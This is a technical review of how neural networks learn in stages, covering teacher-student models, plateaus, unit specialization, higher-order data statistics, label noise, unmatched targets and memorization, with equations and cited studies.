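If p and q are independent, v does not appear in the mean or the covariance. A two-layer network with 512 hidden units and 128 inputs learned m first, then u, and v only after a plateau of more than a million steps. Bardone and Goldt identified these stages by testing the network on inputs with some of the signals removed.

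The same network, trained on CIFAR-10, went quickly from learning Gaussian statistics to learning non-Gaussian ones, without a plateau. To reproduce this in their model, Bardone and Goldt correlated the two hidden variables by setting q to the sign of p. The network then began to use the non-Gaussian signal after about 10,000 steps, and the plateaus disappeared.

A single unit shows why. Leave out the shifted mean, and let Rᵤ and Rᵥ be the overlaps of the unit's weight vector with u and v. While both are small, they approximately follow

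dRᵤ/dt = 2aRᵤ + cRᵥ

dRᵥ/dt = cRᵤ + 4bRᵥ³.

The positive constants a and b measure the strength of the covariance and fourth-order signals. The constant c is positive if p and q are positively correlated and zero if they are independent.

Without the correlation, Rᵤ grows exponentially, but the only term driving Rᵥ's growth is proportional to Rᵥ³. This corresponds to an information exponent of four, so finding v takes about N³ examples. Finding u first doesn't help and can hurt, because the unit's weight vector has a fixed length and turning it toward u reduces Rᵥ.

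With the correlation, Rᵤ increases Rᵥ through the term cRᵤ. Both overlaps start at about 1/√N, so this term is initially about N times as large as Rᵥ³, apart from constants. The unit can then find both directions with roughly N log²N examples. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 50,000 examples, compared with a billion without the correlation. These figures are the best guarantees for each case, and they require different learning rates. At a learning rate low enough for the N³ bound to apply, the correlated case takes about N² log²N examples, or roughly 50 million.

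For a single unit, the guarantee also requires Rᵤ and Rᵥ to start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. If the signs differ, the two overlaps push each other toward zero. A wide network avoids this problem because some of its units start with matching signs.

The correlation makes v visible in the covariance. In the experiment with 128 inputs, the components along u and v have a correlation of about 0.69. The network might therefore learn v from the covariance alone. To check this, Bardone and Goldt tested the network on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. Its loss on these inputs separated from its loss on the full data after about 10,000 steps, so by then it was using non-Gaussian information. They conclude that the covariance starts to align some units with v, and higher-order statistics then drive further learning.

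A teacher-student model with Gaussian inputs can reproduce the same stages. In the target He₁(m·ξ) + He₂(u·ξ) + He₄(v·ξ), the direction m is easy to find, u is harder and v is very hard. Adding the product (u·ξ)(v·ξ) to the target helps the student find v faster, much as in a staircase function. In the mixed cumulant model, correlation between the hidden variables has the same effect.

### The same order in diffusion models

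Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained one on gray-scale CIFAR-10 images. For about 1,000 steps, it removed noise from real images no better than from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. After that, its loss became lower on the real images than on the Gaussian samples. They found the same order with images of faces.

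Bardone and colleagues proved that, for a denoiser with one hidden unit, the mixed cumulant model has the same thresholds as before. Finding v takes about N³ examples if the hidden variables are independent, and a number nearly proportional to N if they are correlated. The researchers acknowledge that N³ is far too high to explain the quick change at step 1,000. The match is qualitative, since the real model is much larger and uses a different optimizer.

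They also found that a student that can match its target exactly may still fail. A denoiser with the ideal activation for data that contain only the signal along v shrinks its weights to zero if the length of its weight vector is unconstrained. Zero is then a stable state rather than a saddle, so no delayed drop follows. A wide ReLU network trained with the optimizer Adam did find v, although the theory predicts that a single ReLU-like unit gets stuck.

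### Amplitudes and phases in natural images

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) looked in photographs for a counterpart to the artificial hidden directions of the mixed cumulant model. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude that sets its strength and a phase that sets its position. If the statistics of a set of images are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine all pairwise correlations between pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. Phases carry most of what people recognize. For example, an image with the phases of a bird photograph and the amplitudes of a snake photograph looks like a noisy bird.

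To see whether a network learns amplitudes or phases first, Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish small patches of cotton and lace. They also tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. When the network began to improve, it did about equally well on the original and swapped patches, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later, it did worse on the swapped patches because it had started to use the phases.

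Phases alone are hard to learn. For artificial inputs with equal variance in every direction and classes that differ only in one wave's phase, a single unit provably needs about N³ examples. Real networks learn phases much sooner, and the uneven variance of images helps explain this. Setting all amplitudes to one made the networks take much longer to start learning. When both classes instead had amplitudes from the same natural images, so that amplitudes could not reveal the class, the networks learned much faster than with equal amplitudes. The effect also appeared in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet.

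This happens because large amplitudes amplify the phase signal. If the wave that carries the signal has a variance of about √N, the leading term of the loss at the start of training rises from about 1/N² to 1/N, the size it would have with an information exponent of two instead of four. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed then falls from about N³ to nearly N. In their simulation, a unit first turned toward all the high-variance directions and later dropped those that did not help with the task.

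### What remains of specialization theory

As in specialization theory, networks in these results learn in stages and can stall between them, and the same mathematics describes how small overlaps grow near a saddle. But the order of the stages comes from the data rather than from symmetry among the units.

The committee machine's symmetric plateau fits this order if one counts the label as another variable. The student finds the shared direction of the teacher units from pairwise correlations between the label and the inputs. It needs correlations between the label and products of three input components to separate the units. The plateau falls between learning from pairwise correlations and learning from higher-order ones, even though the inputs are Gaussian. Symmetry among units still affects details such as the longer plateau in wider committee machines.

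When a network has no known teacher, a drop in loss can thus mean that the network has begun to use new statistics, that its units have specialized, or both. Researchers can test the first with artificial datasets and the second by measuring the angles between units. If the losses on real and Gaussian inputs diverge during the drop while the angles stay the same, specialization is a poor explanation for the drop.

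### Are simple patterns just more frequent?

Networks might learn low-order statistics first because these describe the most frequent patterns. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that networks are biased toward patterns that occur disproportionately often rather than simple ones, and that nature or the way people collect data could make simple patterns common.

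The two explanations are particularly hard to separate in text. A three-word phrase can never occur more often than the two-word phrases it contains, so a model that learned the most frequent phrases first would also learn pairs before triples. Frequency does matter for some kinds of knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that language models go through a long plateau as they learn facts, and that this plateau depends on how often different entities appear in the data.

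But frequency cannot explain every case. In the mixed cumulant model, every input of the second class contains both the covariance signal and the non-Gaussian signal, yet networks find the first long before the second if the hidden variables are independent. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found a similar delay in a four-layer network trained on lists of 32 binary inputs. For each list, the network had to report both the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. It learned the first almost immediately and the second much later. In other experiments, they found that how often a feature occurs also affects how strongly a network represents it, so frequency and complexity probably both matter in real data.

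*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the amount of data. It treats learning as compression. A more complex rule takes longer to describe, so it improves compression only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more than the added length. As the training set grew, networks in the paper's experiments moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as ideal compressors. This would make the change a statistical transition, whereas the mixed cumulant model describes a dynamical escape. Training for longer on a fixed dataset could distinguish the two explanations.

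## Networks whose width grows with the input dimension

When the student and teacher each have K hidden units, the classic equations use about 1.5K² overlaps to summarize the network. With 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, that is 1.5 million overlaps, more than the student's one million weights.

Theorists cannot ignore the small overlaps either. For weight vectors of length one and N inputs, a single random overlap is about 1/√N and hardly affects the error. But with K student units and K teacher units, the squares of all K² overlaps between them add up to about K²/N. When K grows in proportion to N, a regime called extensive width, this sum is comparable to K, the total that K perfectly matched pairs would contribute.

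### What a wide student can learn without specializing

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculated how well the best possible student performs at extensive width. The teacher has random weights and produces noisy labels. The student knows the teacher's architecture, weight distribution and noise level. It averages the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by each network's probability given the data. The number of examples is proportional to N², and therefore to the number of weights. Large language models are in a similar regime, since the most efficient training increases parameters and data in equal proportion.

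A Hermite expansion shows what this much data can determine. If all output weights are equal, the linear part of the teacher depends only on the sum of its weight vectors, which has N entries. The quadratic part depends on a symmetric N × N matrix, or about N²/2 numbers, and the cubic part on about N³/6. For 200 inputs, these counts are 200, 20,100 and 1.35 million. A teacher with 100 hidden units has 20,000 weights, so a training set of similar size is large enough to estimate much of the first two parts but far too small to estimate the third. The student can learn the cubic part only by finding the 20,000 weights that generate it. Until then, everything beyond the quadratic part acts like noise in the labels.

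The first two parts do not reveal the individual teacher units. Suppose the teacher has three units with inner products y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the student has

z₁ = (−y₁ + 2y₂ + 2y₃)/3, z₂ = (2y₁ − y₂ + 2y₃)/3, z₃ = (2y₁ + 2y₂ − y₃)/3.

The z's have the same sum and the same sum of squares as the y's, so the linear and quadratic parts of the two networks agree on every input, even though no student unit matches a teacher unit. The networks first differ in the sum of cubes. For y₁ = 1 and y₂ = y₃ = 0, the teacher's cubes add up to 1 and the student's to 0.56. Any rotation that mixes the hidden units but preserves their sum leaves the linear and quadratic parts unchanged.

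Barbier and colleagues call this stage the universal phase because the best achievable error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's individual weights, so weights of ±1 give the same error as Gaussian ones. The student has learned a quadratic approximation of the teacher and has recovered the teacher's weights at best up to a rotation. Kernel methods, which combine a fixed set of features, cannot get beyond this stage with about N² examples, according to *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023). *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) solved the case where the activation is exactly x². There is then nothing beyond the quadratic part to learn, and with Gaussian weights the student never specializes, however much data it gets.

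### The statistical transition out of the universal phase

For other activations, the best student specializes once the number of examples exceeds a certain multiple of N². How the error changes around this statistical transition depends on the activation. Tanh has no quadratic part, so once the student has learned the linear part, the error stays flat as data is added, then drops suddenly at the transition. With ReLU, the error already falls during the universal phase as the student learns the quadratic part.

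The teacher's output weights determine the order in which units specialize. A unit with a large output weight has more influence on the labels, so identifying it takes fewer examples. When the output weights had two magnitudes, Barbier and colleagues found two transitions, and the first, in which the units with larger weights specialized, reduced the error more. With Gaussian output weights, the transitions form a continuous sequence. If all output weights are equal, the units specialize together.

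Practical algorithms often fail to reach the specialized solution. Barbier and colleagues tested the optimizer Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws random networks according to their probability given the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed specialized when it started near the teacher's weights. When the algorithms started from random weights and the teacher's output weights were all equal, both quickly reached the universal phase and stalled there. The time to escape grew exponentially with N. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also stalled when the output weights had only a few distinct values. The tests were inconclusive for Gaussian output weights.

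Adding units to the student lowered the plateau but did not end it. With ReLU, Adam stalled at twice the best error of the universal phase, the same error as a single network drawn at random from the probable networks. A student with 500 units learning from a teacher with 100 reached about 1.2 times the best error, as if it averaged five such networks, but it did not specialize.

Adding depth creates more stages of partial specialization. With two hidden layers and Gaussian output weights, the first layer specializes with less data than the second. In a test with equal output weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stalled after only the first layer had specialized, while Adam stalled before either had.

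These predictions can also hold for non-Gaussian inputs. Barbier and colleagues tested them on shrunken MNIST digits labeled by a random tanh teacher. The measured errors agreed with the theory except when there were few examples, a discrepancy the researchers attribute to a handful of directions with very high variance.

The derivation is not a proof, but they conjecture that it is exact for two-layer networks whose activation has no quadratic part. They are less sure about activations like ReLU. For x², their equations seem to predict specialization in networks narrower than the input, where a rigorous result rules it out. The two solutions differ by at most about one percent in the quantity used to choose between them, so the prediction could be due to numerical error.

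### Four stages of training

Equilibrium theory does not describe how a network gets from one phase to the next. Zhou and colleagues studied this for one-pass SGD without label noise, in two-layer networks where student and teacher have the same width and all output weights are equal. The student's weights start at full size, and rescaling after each step keeps their total squared length constant, so a saddle at zero weights cannot cause the plateaus.

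Training goes through four stages:

1. **Random start.** All overlaps between student and teacher units are about 1/√N.
2. **Collective learning.** The student learns the teacher's linear part in about N/η examples, where η is the learning rate, and then its quadratic part in about N²/η. The individual overlaps stay small.
3. **Specialization.** A sizable fraction of the student units each develop a large overlap with one teacher unit.
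4. **Refinement.** The pairing of units stays fixed, and the overlaps within pairs approach their final values.

The collective stage has a simple description. In simulations, the overlaps Rᵢₙ between student and teacher units followed a bell curve during this stage. Zhou and colleagues therefore assumed that any small set of overlaps is jointly Gaussian, an approximation they call Gaussian closure. The equations contain averages of products of many overlaps, and under this assumption all the important ones depend on just two quantities,

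S₁ = (1/K) Σᵢₙ Rᵢₙ and S₂ = (1/K) Σᵢₙ Rᵢₙ²,

together with the same two sums for pairs of student units. Four numbers thus replace about 1.5K².

For an activation with only linear and quadratic parts, the resulting equations matched the simulated loss down to zero. For ReLU, tanh and ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU), they matched it down to a plateau, whose height follows from the Hermite coefficients. With ReLU, the linear part accounts for 73 percent of the starting loss and the quadratic part for 23 percent, so 3.3 percent remains when specialization begins. With tanh, which has no quadratic part, about 7 percent remains. The narrow sigmoidal machine with two units had 3.5 percent left at the same point, so at either width specialization affects only a small part of the starting loss.

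### When the units specialize

Once the student has matched the linear and quadratic parts, those parts no longer push its weights, and the next part of the activation has to separate the units. The degree of that next part is the specialization exponent r, the lowest degree above two with a nonzero Hermite coefficient. For tanh, r is three. For ReLU, whose cubic coefficient is zero, r is four. Both functions have an information exponent of one, which would wrongly suggest a quick escape.

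Let ω be the largest overlap of a student unit with any teacher unit, and t the number of examples. Apart from the influence of other units, which Zhou and colleagues assume does not change the scaling, ω follows

dω/dt = (2rηcᵣ/(KN)) ωʳ⁻¹,

where cᵣ is the average square of the activation's degree-r part. Starting from ω₀, the overlap becomes large after about

t = KN / (2r(r − 2)ηcᵣω₀ʳ⁻²).

The width affects ω₀ in two ways. Random overlaps shrink as 1/√N, but each student unit has K teacher units to choose from, and the best of many random candidates is better than a typical one. With 560 units and inputs, a typical overlap is 0.04 and the best of 560 is about 0.13. For ReLU, where t is proportional to 1/ω₀², this head start makes the escape about nine times faster. For large K, ω₀ is about √(2 log K/K), so at a fixed learning rate the student specializes after a number of examples proportional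 to

K^(1 + r/2) / (log K)^((r − 2)/2).

Noise from individual examples can require a lower learning rate. Each random step lengthens the weights slightly, and the rescaling that follows shrinks the useful overlaps. This loss grows as η², while the useful growth is proportional to η. For the growth to win at the start of the plateau, η has to fall as ω₀ʳ⁻², and the number of examples then becomes proportional to

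Kʳ / (log K)ʳ⁻².

A single student unit learning from a single teacher unit would need only about Nʳ⁻¹ examples. The additional factor of K arises because each student unit has to pick out one teacher unit from the summed output of all K.

The table shows what happens when the width doubles from 500 to 1,000 and the input dimension doubles with it.

| Activation | r | Delay at a fixed learning rate | Delay when noise limits the rate |
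|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3 | 5.4 times | 7.2 times |
| ReLU | 4 | 7.2 times | 13 times |

Specialization therefore comes very late in a wide network. A ReLU student with 1,000 units, 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.1 learns the linear part on a scale of 20,000 examples and the quadratic part on a scale of 16 million. The growth equation predicts specialization after roughly ten billion examples, although the theory determines only how this number scales, not its exact size.

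The best student needs a number of examples proportional to N² to specialize, while one-pass SGD with ReLU needs about N³/log N even at a fixed learning rate. So for most of the plateau, the SGD student has already seen enough data to specialize, and the drop comes when the training dynamics escape the plateau. Having more data probably also explains why one-pass SGD escapes in polynomial time, whereas Barbier and colleagues' algorithms, which reused about N² examples, took exponentially long.

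### Measuring the onset

Zhou and colleagues detect specialization in simulations with a measure that does not depend on how the units are numbered. They pair each student unit with a different teacher unit, choose the pairing with the largest total overlap, and average the overlap over the pairs. This permutation-matched overlap is close to one when every student unit is aligned with its own teacher unit. It is above zero even for random weights, because some units overlap by chance and the pairing is chosen to maximize overlap. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the onset of specialization as a rise of 0.1 above the plateau value.

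The tests used activations built to have exponents of three, four, five and six, and networks with up to K = N = 560. At a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the onset times followed the first of the two formulas for all four exponents. A logarithm changes little over this range of widths, so the tests mainly confirm the formula's power of K.

The measure also showed that specialization does not always produce the right pairs. Above degree one, ReLU has only even parts, which have the same value for a weight vector and its opposite. Some student units therefore align with a teacher unit, while others point in the opposite direction. Because the output weights are fixed, further training cannot correct this, and the student never matches the teacher perfectly. For ReLU, the paired overlaps must be squared so that the two signs don't cancel. With tanh, some student units temporarily cancel each other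 before all of them align correctly. ELU has both even and odd parts, and its units align with the right sign from the start, although several may first align with the same teacher unit.

### Quadratic shielding

The tests held the learning rate fixed as the networks grew. The second formula suggests that noise would then slow specialization, but it did not. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to quadratic shielding. After the collective stage, the student's weights lie on a surface where the student's linear and quadratic parts equal the teacher's. Most of the noise from a single example pushes the weights off this surface, but the fast dynamics of the collective stage push them back, so only the much weaker noise along the surface accumulates.

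If the weights stay close to the surface, the student can be trained with a larger learning rate and specializes correspondingly earlier. For ReLU, the gain is a factor of about 75. The specialization time still grows with K in the same way.

In a separate experiment with 100 units and 100 inputs, Zhou and colleagues tested the assumption that SGD stays close to the surface. They made 16 copies of a student on its plateau, trained each on different examples, and measured how far the overlaps of the copies drifted apart. Over intervals much shorter than the 25,000-step recovery time of the quadratic part, the copies separated at the rate expected from the full noise. Over longer intervals they separated more slowly, and the rate depended on the size of the degree-r part, as the theory predicts for noise along the surface.

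### A theory in which the transition disappears

Afanah and Rosenow seem to contradict these results in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*. Their equilibrium theory covers ReLU committee machines of any width at high temperature. The continuous transition remains as long as the teacher's width M is much smaller than the input dimension N, even if the student's width exceeds N. When M is a finite fraction of N, however, the error falls smoothly with more data. At M = N, the error stays at its initial plateau of 0.011.

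When the error is half the squared difference, the height of this plateau is 1/4 − 3/(4π), exactly the value that Zhou and colleagues' formula gives for a ReLU student that matches only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher. Afanah and Rosenow assume perpendicular teacher vectors, which span the whole input space when M = N. The teacher's quadratic part then depends only on the length of the input, so any student with perpendicular units matches it, even if the student has learned nothing about the individual teacher units.

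The missing transition is probably a result of the approximation, which describes the student by three averaged quantities, including S₁ and S₂, and expands the error only to second order in the overlaps. At M = N, S₂ equals one for both random and perfectly specialized students, so it cannot distinguish them. The expansion omits the fourth-degree part that separates ReLU units at extensive width.

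Their own results for large amounts of data support this reading. Assuming the student is already close to the teacher, they find an error of 1/(2α) at every width, where α is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. This error falls below the plateau value once α exceeds about 44, so a student on the plateau would have to specialize at some point to reach the better solution.

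### How specialization looks in a wide network

Specialization thus survives at extensive width, but it starts from a different state. The student units are nearly parallel on the plateau of the narrow committee machine, but stay nearly perpendicular in a wide network. This is because many units jointly match the teacher's linear part, so with 560 units, each vector has to move by only about 6 percent of its length. Nearly perpendicular units before a drop in loss are therefore not evidence against specialization, or evidence that the network is still searching for its first direction. The remaining loss is more informative, since a network at the start of such a search has hardly reduced its loss.

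The drop may also be less abrupt than in a narrow network. A single unit changes quickly once its overlap is large, but the units start with different overlaps. If each followed the growth equation independently, the escape times of 560 ReLU units would vary by about 20 to 25 percent of the plateau length. Because the loss depends on all the units, it could decline gradually even if each unit changes abruptly. Interactions between the units may narrow or widen the spread in escape times.

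The formulas for the onset apply to two-layer networks with fixed output weights, Gaussian inputs of equal variance, a student as wide as its teacher, and fresh examples at every step. Barbier and colleagues found that trainable output weights do not affect the best achievable error but do change the course of training. Uneven input variance may affect the timing more. It greatly shortened the plateaus of narrow networks, and if it does the same at extensive width, the estimate of ten billion examples for the ReLU case would be much too high for natural images.

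## Noisy targets and targets the student cannot match

In most of the models so far, the student could copy its teacher exactly and learned from labels without errors. Real labels contain mistakes, and no real dataset comes from a small network of known form. The student may also have too few units to match the target, or the target may be a different kind of function.

### Label noise

Suppose each label is the teacher's output plus an independent random number with mean zero and variance Δ. This noise averages to zero in the equations for the student-teacher overlaps Rᵢₙ, but it adds the term

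η²Δ⟨g′(xᵢ)g′(xₖ)⟩

to the equation for dQᵢₖ/dα. The student's vectors pick up random components, which make them longer and raise the error.

Saad and Solla, in *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved these equations for small noise and K sigmoidal units in both networks. The student still stalls at an unstable symmetric point and then specializes. A little noise makes the asymmetry grow faster and so shortens the plateau, while larger amounts lengthen it again. After specialization, the error levels off at

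ε = (√3/(6π)) ηΔK.

With two units, a learning rate of 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, the final error is 0.0018, compared with 0.0116 on the noiseless plateau. Noise raises the plateau error by more than it raises the final error, so the drop does not shrink. But the drop is harder to see if the loss is measured on noisy labels, which add Δ/2 = 0.05 to every value. In this example, specialization removes almost 90 percent of the student's true error but only about a fifth of the measured loss.

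Because the final error is proportional to the learning rate η, lowering η during training can bring the error to zero. Lowering η too early would prolong the plateau, so Saad and Solla recommend keeping it large until specialization has begun. In their tests, the error then fell fastest when η decreased as one over the square root of the time since that point.

Noise inside the teacher's hidden units leaves the length of the plateau unchanged, but the student's units already differ somewhat from one another during it. The final error stays above zero even as the learning rate approaches zero, because this noise also changes the average label.

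Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, is a common remedy for noise, but it only does harm in one-pass training of the committee machine. It slows the growth of the asymmetry, and above a critical strength it makes the symmetric point stable. The student then stays on the plateau and never specializes, even if it has enough units and unlimited data.

Noise also makes surplus units costly. If the student has L more sigmoidal units than the teacher's M, all output weights are fixed at one and the learning rate is small, *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* gives a final error of

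ε = (ηΔ/(2π)) (L + M/√3).

The surplus units have no teacher unit to match and fit only noise. With two teacher units, a student with five units ends with 3.6 times the error of a student with two. ReLU students' error also grows with L, but their units do not match individual teacher units even roughly, because many different sets of ReLU units can produce the same sum.

Extra sigmoidal units become useful once the output weights are trainable. In a run with five student and two teacher units, two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other. The output weights in each group added up to the output weight of the matching teacher unit. Each group thus averages several noisy estimates of one teacher unit, and the final error falls as the student gets wider. Wide students can stall on another plateau, where their units are unevenly divided among the teacher units.

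### Students with too few units

A student with fewer units than its teacher keeps some error no matter how long it trains. In *On-line learning of unrealizable tasks*, Scarpetta and Saad (1999) extended the overlap equations to this case and calculated the remaining error for networks with many hidden units.

In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied what the student's units converge to. Their teacher has M sigmoidal units with perpendicular weight vectors of length one and output weights of one. The student's output weights are trainable.

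A student with a single unit does best by averaging. Its vector points along the sum of the teacher vectors and has squared length 1/(2M − 1), and its output weight is M. With the factor of ½ used throughout, its error is

ε₁(M) = (M/π) [π/6 − M arcsin(1/(2M))].

This is also the error of the symmetric plateau when both networks have M units, so a one-unit student's final error is the same as the error at which a matched student plateaus temporarily.

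The smallest student that can specialize without matching its teacher has two units, and its teacher has three. The table compares four states of this student.

| State of the student | Error |
|---|---|
| Zero output | 0.5 |
| Each unit copies one teacher unit, and the third is ignored | 0.167 |
| Both units average all three teacher units | 0.0203 |
| One unit copies a teacher unit, and the other averages the remaining two | 0.0116 |

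In Şimşek and colleagues' simulation, the student ended in the last of these states. The copying unit had the same weights as its teacher unit. The averaging unit had the same direction and length as the student units on the two-unit plateau, and an output weight of two. It exactly reproduces the linear part of the two units it replaces, so the only error is in the higher-degree terms.

An abrupt transition can remain if the state in which both student units average all three teacher units is a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari's formula for splitting a unit shows that it is, because moving the two copies apart in a direction that distinguishes the teacher units lowers the error. If both output weights are 3/2, the asymmetry grows with a time constant of 14.5/η, compared with 21.7/η for a student with three units. A student near this saddle would therefore stall and then improve quickly, but the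 drop removes only 43 percent of the plateau error instead of all of it.

As in matched networks, training reaches this saddle when the output weights are equal and fixed, but may avoid it when they are trainable and start small and random.

Larger students follow a similar pattern. Şimşek and colleagues proved that, if each student unit either copies one teacher unit or averages a group of them, the error is lowest when all but one student unit copy and the last averages the remaining teacher units. For students with 8, 12 or 16 units, training reached this solution from all 20 random starts when the student had less than about 46 percent of the teacher's width. Above about 60 percent, training always reached a solution in which each student unit approximately copies a different teacher unit. This second solution has the lower error only above about 75 percent, so between 60 and 75 percent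 every run ended in the worse of the two. ReLU students converged to similar configurations.

### When the unlearned part of a target acts as noise

One can split a target of another kind into a part the student already represents and a remainder r. In one-pass training, the random effect of the remainder enters the equation for Q much like label noise of variance ⟨r²⟩, while its systematic effect, the average ⟨g′(xᵢ) r yₙ⟩, pulls student unit i toward hidden direction n. The remainder behaves like noise as long as this pull is negligible. For example, at an overlap of 0.03, a cubic remainder pulls with about a thousandth of its full strength.

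This approximation can work well on a plateau, and Barbier and colleagues' universal phase relies on the same idea. It fails when specialization begins, because the neglected pull is what separates the units. It can also fail from the start. In the example with two student and three teacher units, treating the third teacher unit as noise would suggest that the student copies the other two, giving an error of 0.167, which is 14 times too high. The third unit's linear part pulls on the student's units even at zero overlap.

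In some models, a larger teacher is exactly equivalent to noise. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* (1995) shows this for two networks with binary weights and outputs, one of which is the perceptron, a network with a single unit. When the equivalent noise is weak, the perceptron improves abruptly at a certain amount of data, though it does not learn the teacher perfectly. When the noise is strong, this statistical transition disappears, so a target that the student cannot match can make improvement gradual rather than abrupt.

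Many sharp changes can also add up to a smooth curve. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied noisy teachers whose feature strengths follow a power law with exponent β, aiming to transfer knowledge to a smaller student. As the number of examples n grows, the features become learnable one after another, each through a jump in its overlap. While features are still being learned, the best achievable error falls smoothly as n^(1/(2β) − 1), so the jumps are not visible in the error alone. For β = 1, quadrupling the data halves the error.

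The student's activation may also differ from the function that generated the labels. This need not limit a wide network, which can combine many of its own units to approximate that function. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) describes conditions under which such a network learns a function of a single direction in stages, through polynomial approximations of increasing degree. This order can break down if the activation lacks terms of some degrees, or if the target's lowest-degree terms are zero.

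If the student's activation has low-degree nonlinear parts that the teacher lacks, the student can align with the teacher's direction and then lose that alignment. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for this unlearning, in which the output weights grow without limit while the first layer's overlap with the teacher shrinks to zero.

### Memorizing a finite dataset

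With a fixed training set, a student can fit the labels without finding the teacher. This can happen even when the labels are noiseless and the student has the teacher's architecture. Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, analyzed this case for networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. They compared typical students with the teacher, and also with other students drawn independently for the same training set. Three kinds of solution appeared:

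| Solution | Units match particular teacher units | Units match those of another student trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation-symmetric | No | No |
| Memorizing | No | Yes |
| Specialized | Yes | Yes |

In the memorizing solution, the training set selects particular weight vectors, but these are unrelated to individual teacher units. The student's units have broken their permutation symmetry, yet the student generalizes poorly. Differences among its units are therefore not sufficient evidence of specialization.

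At moderate training temperature, a typical student goes from the symmetric to the specialized solution as the amount of data increases. Close to zero temperature, with slight weight decay, it goes from the memorizing to the specialized solution. The transition from memorizing to specialized is discontinuous even for ReLU networks, whereas Afanah and Rosenow's simpler calculation gave a continuous one.

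Nwemadji and colleagues also trained students with ten units and 500 inputs by gradient descent on the full training set. Students that started from random weights followed the memorizing solution unless the training set had at least about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU units or 2.5 for sigmoidal units. Gradient descent therefore needed over 11,000 examples to learn a teacher with 5,000 weights, while the best possible student needs only one example per weight to reach zero error. A student that left the memorizing solution late in training, without new data, would show the delayed generalization known as grokking.

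Moderate weight decay is compatible with specialization here, whereas Saad and Solla found no benefit from it in one-pass training. With slightly noisy labels, the transition occurs at one example per weight as long as the decay is no stronger than the value that matches the teacher's weight distribution. Stronger decay delays the transition and can prevent it.

A network can also memorize while learning a rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) introduced a solvable model in which a network has to do both.

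Maleknia and Sato trained their two-unit tanh network on 100 noisy examples of the target 2 tanh(x), with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. A single unit can represent this target, so the student has one more than it needs. Over two million steps of gradient descent, the student first stalled on a plateau, then stayed close to the target for a long time, and finally settled on a solution that fitted the noise.

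They describe this as a path past two saddles to an attractor, a state that draws in nearby trajectories. Without noise, the target itself is an attractor. With noise, the gradient of the training loss at the target is almost never zero, so the second saddle has to lie slightly away from it. This saddle is plausibly a duplicated version of the single unit that best fits the noisy data. When the student leaves such a saddle, its two units differentiate to fit noise, so the training error falls while the error on new data rises.

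Maleknia and Sato proved that for small noise the best fit to the data is very likely unique, apart from symmetries of the network, if there are at least as many examples as weights and the weights stay finite. The proof does not rule out other local minima, so only simulations support their finding that every run reached the same solution.

### Specialization without a teacher

The student's units can match the teacher's one to one only if the teacher has the same kind and number of units. The error can fall to zero only if the student can represent the target and any label noise averages out. An unstable state with undifferentiated units can exist without any of these conditions, since Fukumizu and Amari's construction does not depend on the target. Leaving such a state improves predictions on new data only if the units separate along structure also present in the new data.

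For natural data, one could therefore define specialization as a change in which interchangeable units take on distinct functions and the network gets better on new data. Both parts are necessary because units can differ just from their random starting weights or from memorizing different examples. Attention heads can also differ without specializing.

A stricter definition would also require the same functions to reappear in networks trained on separate samples. This would exclude memorizing solutions, whose units depend on the particular training set. But it could also exclude genuine learning in ReLU networks, where two equally good students may divide the same function among their units differently. Depth adds another difficulty because *Student Specialization in Deep ReLU Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (2019) defines specialization by comparing student units with teacher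 units in the same layer, and natural data provide no teacher layers.

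## Repeated data compared with a single pass

The theory's fifth assumption is that training uses each example only once. The student's weights are then independent of the next example, so with Gaussian inputs, the inner products of the student's and teacher's weights with that example are jointly Gaussian. The student's error on the example, measured before the student trains on it, also equals its generalization error on average, so the student cannot fit its training data better than new data.

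Neither property holds when training reuses an example. A step on the example ξ changes a unit's weight vector by (η/N)δξ, where δ is the error signal. The squared length of ξ is about N, so the weight vector's inner product with ξ changes by about ηδ. Its inner product with another random example changes by only about ηδ/√N, which is 100 times smaller for a network with 10,000 inputs. Since δ depends on the label of ξ, the unit's response to ξ now does too, even if the weights have no overlap with the teacher.

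### Two steps on the same batch

Dandi and colleagues call this trace of the labels hidden progress. It explains how two steps on the same batch can find the direction of He₃. In their simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, a single unit clearly overlapped with the target direction after the second step, while a unit given a new batch at every step learned nothing in the same time.

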